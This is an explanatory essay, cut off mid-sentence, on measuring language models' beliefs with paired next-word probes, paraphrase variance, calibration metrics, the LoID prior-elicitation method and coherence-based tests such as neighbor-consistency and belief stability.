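# Contrastive probes and paraphrase variance as measures of a language model's beliefs

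## What a paired probe asks, and the terms needed to judge the answer

A paired probe is a test of what a language model treats as true. Researchers give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The impact of hypertension on risk of stroke is", and compare the probabilities it assigns to two opposing next words, "positive" and "negative". If "positive" is much more probable, they read this as a belief that high blood pressure goes with a higher risk of stroke. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) tried this prompt, among others, in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, while extracting background knowledge from language models for use in statistics.

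A different wording of the sentence might give a different result, so the researcher repeats the probe with other templates. A template is one wording of the sentence with slots for the things it is about, and templates with the same meaning are paraphrases. For example, another template might produce "The relationship between hypertension and risk of stroke is". The researcher then treats the average result over the paraphrases as the strength of the belief, and the spread of the results as the model's uncertainty. Both interpretations are contested. Researchers want a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim expressed as a probability, and a paired probe produces a number that looks like one.

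### From token probabilities to log-odds

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The token probability of "positive" is the model's probability that this word comes next, given the exact text before it.

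Suppose, with invented figures, that "positive" has probability 0.03 and "negative" 0.01, while the remaining 0.96 goes to other words like "significant" and "well". The odds of "positive" against "negative" are 3 to 1. The share of the two words' combined probability that goes to "positive" is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. The log-odds score is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.10.

| Odds of "positive" to "negative" | Share of "positive" in the two-word total | Log-odds score |
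|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.30 |

Swapping the two words flips the sign, so odds of 1 to 3 give −1.10. A share can't exceed 1, but a log-odds score has no upper or lower limit, which is why Rezaeimanesh and colleagues could use it directly as a coefficient in a regression.

Some real figures help to fix the scale. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, printed log-probabilities from BERT-large, an early language model that fills in blanks. For the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, "Paris" had −0.5 and "London" −3.5. Read as natural logarithms, the difference of 3.0 means odds of about 20 to 1. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, "Rome" and "Florence" tied at −1.8, so the odds were about even. (The answer is Florence.)

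The two words' probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The log-odds score is therefore the difference between their raw scores and doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary. It also doesn't show whether either word is likely. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give a score of 1.10, and so do 0.0003 and 0.0001. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure with the same limitation, dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" to measure a model's confidence in an answer. It leaves out responses where neither word is among the top predicted tokens.

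### What a model writes, what it finds probable, what it encodes

People use "confidence" for at least three things. One is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. Another is the probability it assigns to a word or sentence, which is the only one of the three that a paired probe measures. A third is any information about the answer in its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output.

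The idea extends from single words to whole sentences. A model's log-probability for a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In an example from *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2 and the same sentence with "Thimphu" scores −8.4. The opening words are identical, so their contribution cancels. The difference of 2.2 comes from the endings and gives odds of about 9 to 1 for Kampala. A paired probe is the smallest case of this comparison, with two endings of one word each.

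Asking the model for a judgement is a different measurement from reading its probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared reading the probabilities directly with three ways of asking the model in words, and its title is its conclusion. More recent work suggests that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that in Google's Gemma 3 27B, activations just after the answer explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens left unexplained.

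An answer's token probability also depends on the text in front of it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. With the bare question, the average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. The ranking of the answers changed too, and the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the shift came from changes to the instruction. I think this is the best reason to distrust any single template.

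Activations are harder to read. A common tool is an internal probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict something, here whether an answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a probe for each of three open models and tested it on about 1,700 factual questions. The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Unlike the probability scores, the probes learned from answers labelled right or wrong, which gave them an advantage.

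*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a weaker result for activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations just before the answer predicted both the model's stated confidence and a confidence score based on probabilities. They predicted each measure well beyond what the other measure could explain, and the paper describes the two as "lossy readouts" of something richer. But the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly (0.59, where 0.5 is chance), about as well as the probability-based score did (0.62). Gekhman and colleagues' classifier saw the question together with a finished answer, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

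### Calibration

Whichever quantity one picks, the standard way to check it against the world is to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and eight are right, its confidence is calibrated. If only five are right, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the hypertension probe alone can't show whether the model is calibrated.

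Real confidence scores vary from answer to answer, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. For each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the fraction of right answers, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |fraction right − average confidence|

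The usual version divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, pointed out that most neural network predictions have high confidence, so one or two bins determine nearly the whole result. Within those bins, overconfident and underconfident answers can also cancel out and make a poorly calibrated model look good. Their adaptive calibration error sets the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of answers give estimates closer to the true error, and that the usual estimate is most biased for perfectly calibrated models.

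Answers can be useless even when calibration error is low. For example, someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalizes such guessing. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

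| Ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence, eight right | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% confidence, five right | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% confidence, five right | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The 0.25 in the middle row is a useful baseline because a model that always reports 50% gets that Brier score whatever the facts are. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) measured adaptive calibration error and Brier score on several thousand facts, using one wording per fact. Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model, scored 0.114 and 0.155 respectively. The older BERT-large scored 0.452 and 0.373, so its Brier score was worse than if it had always reported 50%.

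If the forecaster in the bottom row of the table heard each question in ten wordings and gave the same answer with 80% confidence every time, it would be perfectly consistent but still wrong half the time. In a paired probe, this would appear as a log-odds score of 1.39 on every template, with a spread of zero. The general problem is shared bias, an error that shifts every paraphrase's score in the same direction. For example, adding 1 to every score raises the average by 1 but leaves the spread unchanged.

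Shared bias of this kind is easy to produce. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) compared language models with a rule that always gives the most common answer for the type of question. The rule gives the same answer across paraphrases 100% of the time but is right only 23.1% of the time, so treating its agreement as confidence would overstate its accuracy by 77 percentage points. They also trained a small BERT model to give matching answers across paraphrases. When they did this without the usual word-prediction training alongside it, agreement rose from 58.2% to 80.8% while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

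In the untouched models, the types of fact with more consistent answers also tended to have more accurate ones, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy. But it still needs a separate check against the truth.

### Early history: filling in the blank

The paired probe is related to an older method, the fill-in-the-blank test. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which word a model ranked first. On their largest collection, about 34,000 facts, BERT-large chose the right word 32.3% of the time. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities. They wrote a single template for each relation by hand and knew that another wording could raise or lower the score, so they called their results a lower bound on what the models knew. Wiland and colleagues later catalogued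 other weaknesses. The test allowed only one-token answers, and "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents.

Around 2021, researchers turned to the wording itself. Elazar and colleagues wrote and collected 328 templates for 38 relations and counted how often two paraphrases drew the same answer from a model. The best model, again BERT-large, gave the same answer 61.1% of the time. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly gave Amsterdam when the template used "was born in", but gave Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg for a third wording. Larger collections followed, including the roughly 6.5 million prompts that Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba built for *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024). Llama3-8B gave matching answers for about 2% of prompt pairs when given only an instruction, and for 40% when given four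 worked examples in the same template. Some of the disagreement was probably about the format of the answer rather than the fact. All these percentages describe models far behind current ones.

### Three views of what would show a belief

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues built the LoID method on the view that opposing words and many paraphrases reveal both a model's belief and its uncertainty. That view builds on the earlier work described above, which treated disagreement between wordings as a signal worth measuring.

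On a rival view, the evidence for a model's beliefs is coherence, which means that its answers about different but related claims agree with logic and probability. Elazar and colleagues had already noted that a consistent model should complete "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" differently. Testing only paraphrases of "Birds can" would not reveal a model that completes both the same way.

On the most sceptical view, output probabilities alone cannot establish that a model has a belief, however many sentences one tries, and the evidence must include what happens inside the model.

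Experiments bear on several questions that divide these views. A preference for "positive" might reflect the claim about strokes or only the model's habits with the word. Two phrasings might give different scores because the model is unsure or because they differ slightly in meaning. Two other open questions are how well agreement across phrasings predicts correctness and whether beliefs extracted this way improve predictions on real data.

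## The view that opposing words and many paraphrases reveal a belief and its uncertainty

LoID (Logit-Informed Distributions) turns paired probes into numbers that a statistical model can use. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi introduced it in *What Language Models Know But Don't Say*, posted on January 24, 2026. A later version of the paper, by Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, expands the tests from ten data sets to fifteen and changes how the method expresses uncertainty.

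The method is for people who have too little data, or data from an unrepresentative group. One data set in the later version contains the records of 508 patients with head and neck cancer. The cancer returned in 118 of them, of whom 87.6% had not used marijuana, compared with 73.5% of the rest. A statistical model fitted to these records alone could make marijuana look protective. The researchers say this pattern contradicts medical evidence, and they suspect sampling bias or confounding (some other difference between the groups). They therefore give the statistical model a starting assumption taken from a language model, then use the records to adjust it. This only helps if the language model is closer to the truth than the records are.

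The starting assumption needs two numbers for each feature (a column of the data, such as age or marijuana use). One is a best guess at the feature's effect, and the other determines how easily the records can change that guess.

### From a sentence to a score

The researcher begins with a sentence that puts everything relevant before the final word, which the model predicts. The models that LoID uses process text from left to right, so the probability of a word depends only on the text before it. "The impact of hypertension on risk of stroke is" names both conditions before the model predicts the next word, whereas in "There is a positive link between hypertension and stroke", the model would have to predict "positive" before it reached either condition.

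The sign of the belief also depends on how the sentence describes the outcome. With "risk of stroke" in the sentence, "positive" means that hypertension goes with more strokes. If the researcher wrote "chance of avoiding a stroke" instead, the same belief would have the opposite sign.

Next, the researcher runs the model once on the unfinished sentence and reads two probabilities, P+ for "positive" and P− for "negative". (The later version's formula for P− prints "positive" by mistake, but its diagram of the method shows the intended meaning.) The method is simplest when each word is one token, as both were in all four models the researchers tried: GPT-2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. They chose Gemma 2 27B for their main experiments.

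The two probabilities usually add up to much less than 1, so LoID rescales them to give the share that goes to "positive":

p = P+ / (P+ + P−)

It then converts this share to a log-odds score, which the papers call a logit preference score:

log-odds score = log(p / (1 − p))

The total P+ + P− cancels, which leaves log(P+ / P−), so the rescaling has no effect on the score.

The researcher repeats all this with other templates. LoID uses ten, and the later version prints five as examples:

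- The impact of *feature* on *outcome* is
- The relationship between *feature* and *outcome* is
- The role of *feature* in *outcome* is
- When considering *feature*, the effect on *outcome* is
- The correlation between *feature* and *outcome* is

These templates are only roughly synonymous, since two things can be correlated without either affecting the other. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tried between 2 and 20 templates and chose ten because it gave the best predictions on most of their tuning data sets. The choice was empirical and not based on a theory of belief.

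The average of the ten scores is the belief strength, and their standard deviation is the paraphrase spread.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a researcher fills in the five printed templates with "hypertension" and "risk of stroke", and the model gives the probabilities below. All the probabilities are invented.

| Template | P+ | P− | p | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The impact of... | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 2.30 |
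| The relationship between... | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| The role of... | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| When considering... | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| The correlation between... | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The scores add up to 7.09, so the belief strength is 1.42, which corresponds to odds of about 4.1 to 1 for "positive". To measure the spread, the researcher subtracts 1.42 from each score and squares the differences, which add up to 1.45. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of templates) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.60.

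LoID gives every template equal weight, even though the model assigns the two words a combined probability of 33% in the top row and only 12% in the bottom row.

All five templates favour "positive" here and differ only in how strongly. If every score were 1.42 lower, the average would be zero and some templates would favour "negative", but the spread would still be 0.60. The spread therefore shows whether the templates differ on the direction of an effect only when it is compared with the average.

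With so few templates, the result also depends heavily on individual ones. Leaving out the template in the top row would lower the belief strength to 1.20 and the spread to 0.40, making the model look about a third less uncertain.

### What the prior does in a regression

LoID's two numbers go into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes such as having a stroke or not. Its equation, as *Logistic regression models* (2025) writes it, is

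ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + ... + βₚxₚ

Here θ is the probability of the outcome, each x is the value of a feature and each β is a coefficient. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome. A coefficient of 0 means the feature makes no difference to the prediction. A coefficient of 1.42 means each extra unit of the feature multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 4.1.

An ordinary regression estimates the coefficients from the data alone. A Bayesian regression starts with a prior for each coefficient, a probability distribution that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. For each prior, LoID uses a Normal distribution centred on the belief strength, and the paraphrase spread determines its width.

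With the invented figures, the centre is 1.42. If the spread of 0.60 is the prior's standard deviation, 95% of the prior's probability lies between 0.24 and 2.60. So the regression starts, before any patient data, with a 99% probability that hypertension is associated with more strokes.

The data then pull the coefficient away from this starting point. How far they pull it is easiest to see in linear regression, where an exact formula exists. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give it for many coefficients at once. For a single coefficient it reduces to a weighted average:

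final coefficient = (prior weight × prior mean + data weight × data estimate) / (prior weight + data weight)

The prior weight is 1 divided by the prior's variance, which is its standard deviation squared. The data weight is 1 divided by the square of the data estimate's standard error, which gets smaller as the sample grows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the data alone would put the coefficient at 0.20:

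| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Standard error of the data estimate | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.39 |

In the top row, the prior and the data have equal weight, so the result is halfway between them. The middle row has about nine times as many patients, so the data dominate. In the bottom row, the templates agree closely, so the data hardly matter. If the language model is wrong about this feature, its error passes almost unchanged into the regression.

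Zou and Liu also give a condition for when such a prior helps in linear regression with uncorrelated features. They compare its expected squared error with that of a flat prior, under which the data alone determine the estimate. The prior does at least as well at every sample size if its mean is within about 1.41 standard deviations of the true coefficient. If the mean is further off, the prior helps only in small samples and does harm in larger ones. The belief strength can therefore be wrong by up to 0.85 without doing harm on average if the spread is 0.60, but only by up to 0.14 if the spread is 0.10.

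Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues instead use the No-U-Turn Sampler, an algorithm that draws many sets of coefficients, more often those that fit both the prior and the data, and average the draws. The balance between prior and data works in much the same way.

### From the odds of a word to the size of an effect

This procedure uses log-odds for two different things. The probe's log-odds compare the probabilities of two words, while the coefficient describes how the log-odds of a stroke change with hypertension. The probe's scores have no upper or lower limit, so they have the right range to serve as coefficients, but they may not have the right size. If "positive" is 4.1 times as probable as "negative", it doesn't follow that hypertension multiplies the odds of a stroke by 4.1.

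A language model might be almost certain of a tiny effect. Suppose a feature raises the odds of a disease by 2%, and this is so well known that the model favours "positive" over "negative" by 100 to 1 on every template. The correct coefficient is 0.02, but LoID would centre its prior at 4.6, which has the right sign but is more than 200 times too large. The spread across templates would be zero, so the regression would treat 4.6 as certain.

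The authors interpret the average as the direction and strength of an influence. I think it is a much safer guide to direction than to strength. The later version, for example, describes a power plant for which the language model gave effects in a plausible direction but of the wrong size.

A related problem is that the probe sentence doesn't specify units. A coefficient for age in years is a tenth of the coefficient for age in decades. The later version gives the features a common unit by rescaling them so that one unit equals one standard deviation, but the results can be odd if yes-or-no features are rescaled too. If 10% of the patients have hypertension, one standard deviation is 0.3, so the step from not having it to having it is 3.3 units. With a coefficient of 1.42 per unit, having hypertension would multiply the odds of a stroke by about 113.

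### Two definitions of the variance

The two versions of the paper calculate the prior's width differently. In the first, Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi set the variance to

σ² = α + γ × paraphrase spread

where α and γ are positive constants. They tuned both to get the best predictions, measured by AUC, which is the chance that the regression ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. They describe the adjustment as a way to reduce overconfidence and give the data more influence.

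The constant α sets a minimum variance, which applies even if all ten templates give the same score. The constant γ controls how much disagreement among the templates adds to the variance. The authors chose both constants by checking predictions against known outcomes, so the final width reflects the language model's scores and also how far the priors could be trusted on the data sets used for tuning. This tuning improves the prior, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the spread by itself measures uncertainty.

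The later version drops both constants and uses the raw spread, though its notation leaves some doubt about how. An appendix introduces σ as the prior's standard deviation, but the formula below it sets σ², the variance, equal to the standard deviation of the scores. The choice visibly affects the worked example. The constants in the example's last row are invented.

| Rule | Prior standard deviation | 95% range for the coefficient | Prior probability of a positive effect |
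|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation = spread | 0.60 | 0.24 to 2.60 | 99% |
| Variance = spread | 0.78 | −0.10 to 2.94 | 97% |
| Variance = 0.5 + 1 × spread | 1.05 | −0.64 to 3.48 | 91% |

All three rules use the same five sentences and probabilities, but only the top one gives a 95% range that excludes the possibility that hypertension has no effect.

Using the raw spread as the prior's standard deviation can produce a prior that strongly favors effects near zero when the language model has no information about a feature. Suppose five templates give scores of 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. The model is close to evenly split on every wording, which suggests that it has no information about the effect. But the average score is 0 and the spread is only 0.08, so the prior puts nearly all its probability on coefficients between −0.15 and 0.15.

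In a regression, a prior centred on zero expresses uncertainty only if it is also wide, and consistent fifty-fifty answers make it narrow. Yet when the later version discusses data from a bank's marketing calls, it describes near-zero priors as "indicating maximal uncertainty", which is a natural description of a word choice at even odds but not of a narrow regression prior. The first version's α guards against this narrowing, but the later version has no such safeguard.

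Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also tried entropy, which handles this case better. It measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two words, from zero when one word gets all of it to a maximum of 0.69 at even odds. The average entropy of the five nearly even templates above would be about 0.69, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08. For the hypertension example, it would be 0.49. But entropy ignores disagreement between templates. Five templates at odds of 10 to 1 for "positive" have the same average entropy as five split between 10 to 1 for and 10 to 1 against. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues preferred the raw spread because it gave better predictions on average.

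Their third candidate was the standard deviation of log P+ − log P−. As the cancellation above shows, this difference equals the log-odds score, so it doesn't reflect the words' total probability either. The later version nevertheless presents it as an improvement in one respect, on the grounds that skipping the rescaling makes it sensitive to cases where both words are improbable. Despite the equivalence, the reported AUCs for the two measures differ, averaging 0.714 for the raw spread and 0.667 for this one, so the code probably did something that the printed formulas don't show.

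### The case for calling the result a belief

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues argue for LoID largely by comparing it with asking the model directly. AutoElicit, an earlier method, prompts a language model to write out the mean and standard deviation of each prior as numbers. It does this many times, with the model playing different roles, and combines the answers. Generated text varies from run to run, so the priors do too. LoID generates no text, and the same prompt in the same model gives the same two probabilities. When the researchers repeated their experiments five times, the results were practically identical.

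A researcher could make written answers repeatable too by always taking the most probable next token, but that would discard the degree of preference. In the worked example, "positive" is the more probable of the two words on all five templates, so odds of 10 to 1 would produce the same answer as odds of 2 to 1. LoID measures the degree of preference for each sentence without asking the model to state it.

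The method also doesn't depend on how the model describes its own confidence. The paper reports that language models tend to produce overconfident priors when asked for them explicitly. Training might teach a model to sound certain or to hedge, regardless of its token probabilities. I find this a persuasive reason not to take stated confidence at face value. But ignoring it may discard useful evidence, because Kumaran and colleagues found that one model's stated confidence reflects information that the answer's token probabilities don't.

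Someone who knows that high blood pressure causes strokes will agree with the claim however it is phrased, while someone who is guessing may follow the wording. LoID applies the same idea to a language model. If the model's preference changes between paraphrases, LoID treats this as uncertainty and widens the prior, which gives the data more weight. Older methods that rely on a single template cannot make this adjustment.

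If a model's preference swings from "positive" to "negative" between sentences that mean the same thing, its average preference should not be treated as firm knowledge. LoID also relies on the converse, that steady preferences can be trusted, but this is less certain because the same bias can affect every paraphrase. Zou and Liu studied priors that models wrote out as numbers and found that the errors were almost the same from one paraphrase to the next, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

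The method needs no fine-tuning or worked examples, and the language model never sees the data that the regression will use. Each feature takes ten runs of the model, or about a minute on the authors' two graphics processors. By their count, AutoElicit takes more than 100 runs. But the method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also needs features with meaningful names, because a language model can't have a belief about a column labelled only "feature_7".

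Repeatability removes the noise that comes from sampling text, but the researcher still has to choose the templates. Another set of ten could give a different average and spread, and researchers can't detect this by rerunning the original ten.

The researchers acknowledge the method's weakest point, which is that the preference for one word "may also reflect other patterns learned during training". They use sentences whose grammar doesn't favour either word, and hypothesize that the preference then comes mainly from the meaning. Neutral grammar removes one source of error, but a word can be common after a phrase for reasons unrelated to grammar, and "negative" can mean "harmful" as well as "lower". Their experiments with longer prompts raise a similar concern about the ordinary templates, which are also text for the model to complete. When they put a sentence of medical explanation before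 the probe, predictions became worse on average, and they suggest that the model may have been completing the text in line with the explanation.

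## The view that beliefs show in how related answers fit together

LoID's ten templates are all wordings of the same question, so a model that has only learned to write "positive" after sentences about hypertension and stroke may do so on all ten. Someone who believes that high blood pressure causes strokes will also expect fewer strokes among patients who take drugs to lower it, and will want a reason before giving up the belief. On the coherence view, researchers should look for similar signs in a language model by checking whether it accepts what follows from the belief, whether it understands related facts, and how it responds when someone disputes the belief.

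### Testing what follows from a claim

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) ran an early set of these tests on small models with about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained the models to answer questions or to judge statements true or false.

For paraphrases they used the same measure as Elazar and colleagues, the share of pairs that get the same answer. The share was 69.5% on one data set, with pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?", but only 25.8% on another, with pairs such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to" and "Mary Lowe Good has relation 'winner of' to". Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because Mary Good won several awards and a model that named a different correct one each time would count as inconsistent.

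In the entailment test, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that it has a brain. When the models correctly accepted the first claim in such a pair, they also got the consequence right 85.6% of the time. In the contrapositive test, a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates. The models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time.

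These two percentages look hard to reconcile, but the same contradictions can produce both. The counts below are invented to match them, for 1,000 pairs like the one about vipers:

| | Accepts "has a brain" | Denies "has a brain" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts "is a vertebrate" | 801 | 135 |
| Denies "is a vertebrate" | 37 | 27 |

The model contradicts itself in 135 cases. The entailment test counts these as failures out of all 936 accepted claims, which gives a pass rate of 86%. The contrapositive test counts the same failures out of the 162 denied consequences, which gives a pass rate of 17%. The lower figure means that when the model wrongly denied a consequence, it rarely gave up the claim behind it, not that it contradicted itself five times out of six overall.

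The high figure doesn't show that the model connects the two facts, because a model that learned them separately would also pass the entailment test. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried changing beliefs. They trained a model a little further to reverse its answer on one claim, recorded which of its other answers changed, and repeated this for each of 10,444 claims. They could see no reason why some answers changed together and others didn't. If changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A should also change C in a logically consistent model, but this happened only 67% of the time, and 24% of the time on the data set with the vipers. However, the extra training may also change answers unrelated to the claim.

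The researchers concluded that their models had only limited belief-like qualities. Current models are much larger, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested larger models. They first measured self-consistency, a common measure of confidence, by asking each question 30 times in identical wording, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counting how often the answers matched. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 995 questions correctly every time. The researchers then placed a conversation before each of these questions in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, for example, but switched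 to Jacob Palis when the agents in the conversation named him.

Perfect self-consistency therefore didn't separate secure facts from fragile ones. The researchers' alternative is the Neighbor-Consistency Belief score, which measures how well a model answers questions close to the original. One original question asks which single from the album *Moon Safari*, by the French duo AIR, also featured in a 1999 film. The answer is "Sexy Boy". The neighbouring questions are of three types:

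- a yes-or-no question about an attribute of the answer, such as whether "Sexy Boy" is on *Moon Safari*
- a yes-or-no question about something that must be true if the answer is right, such as whether the song came out before a certain date
- a multiple-choice question in which the model has to pick the answer out from similar things, using a fact that the original question doesn't mention

DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, wrote the neighbouring questions for 2,000 facts. Automatic checks then removed unclear or wrong questions. In some of these checks, one model answered each question blind and another searched the web. A question was kept only if at least two of three human experts approved it, which left about eight questions per fact.

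The score is

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of attempts on which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for its m neighbours. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model always gets the original right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. The product of the four is 0.162, its fourth root is 0.63, and so the score is 0.63. An ordinary average would give 0.75. The formula punishes a single weak neighbour heavily, and one that the model never gets right brings the whole score to zero.

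Because the formula counts correct answers, a model with a coherent set of false beliefs also scores badly. If it placed a town in the wrong county and answered every related question accordingly, its answers would all fit together but its score would be close to zero. The score is better described as a measure of how well a model knows the facts related to a given fact.

To test it, the researchers took only facts with perfect self-consistency, ranked them by score, and compared the top and bottom 35% when the model saw one misleading contribution from a peer:

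| Model | Fall in accuracy, high-scoring facts | Fall in accuracy, low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The gap is consistent across the four models, so the score detects something that self-consistency misses, and one case suggests what that might be. A model answered "Belfast" every time it was asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began. But it answered "no" when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. When the researchers then showed it a text asserting that, according to verified records, Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, it changed its answer to the railroad question to Burnham Junction. Rewording that question would probably not have revealed this weakness, since any wording would include the railroad's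 name, which suggests the answer.

These results are only indirect evidence against paraphrase tests, because self-consistency repeats one wording, which is an easier test than agreement across ten wordings. A training experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong and trained it on 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers about them. It then answered 92.4% of the plain questions correctly, but only 30.9% on average under misleading context. When they trained it further to give the same answer whatever text came first, the figures were 93.0% and 60.6%. Training on many phrasings of a fact evidently doesn't make the model's answers resistant to misleading context. The improvement from the second method may not reflect firmer belief either, because that training directly rewarded the model for ignoring the preceding text.

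### Keeping a belief alongside other beliefs

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) drops the requirement that the answers be correct. It adapts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief should stay probable when the believer supposes anything else they don't reject. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris.

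The method uses a probe that reads the model's activations. The probe is trained on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". For a new statement, it gives probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". If "true" is the most probable, the researchers count the statement as one of the model's beliefs, whether or not it is true. If the probe classifies the statement as either "true" or "neither", they count it as one the model doesn't reject.

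They then combine each belief P with every other unrejected statement x in a sentence of the form "Given x, P". A second probe, trained on sentences of this kind, estimates the probability that the combination is true. The threshold for keeping a belief is the lowest "true" probability among all the model's beliefs on the topic, and

stability of P = number of statements x for which "Given x, P" stays above the threshold / number of statements x tried

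Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had 629 beliefs about the locations of cities, and pairing each one with each of 1,212 other statements makes 762,348 sentences. A belief that stayed above the threshold for 1,067 of the 1,212 statements would have a stability of 0.88. The researchers measured stability in 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three domains. The median of the models' average stabilities was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions.

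For the median model in each domain, the probability assigned to P explained between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability, so stability is not just a restatement of that probability. Claims that were unusually stable or unstable for their probability in one model also tended to be so in others. This could reflect how the claims relate to other beliefs, but it could also reflect their wording, since all the models received the same sentences.

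The most useful experiment compares beliefs of nearly equal strength. For each model, Dies and colleagues paired claims whose probabilities differed by less than 0.006 on average but whose stabilities differed. They asked the model whether each claim was true or false and then challenged it three times, with messages like "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each message they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. A claim's movement is the average size of the changes in this probability. If the probability went from 0.90 to 0.70, then to 0.80, and then stayed there, the movement would be 0.10, the average of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.

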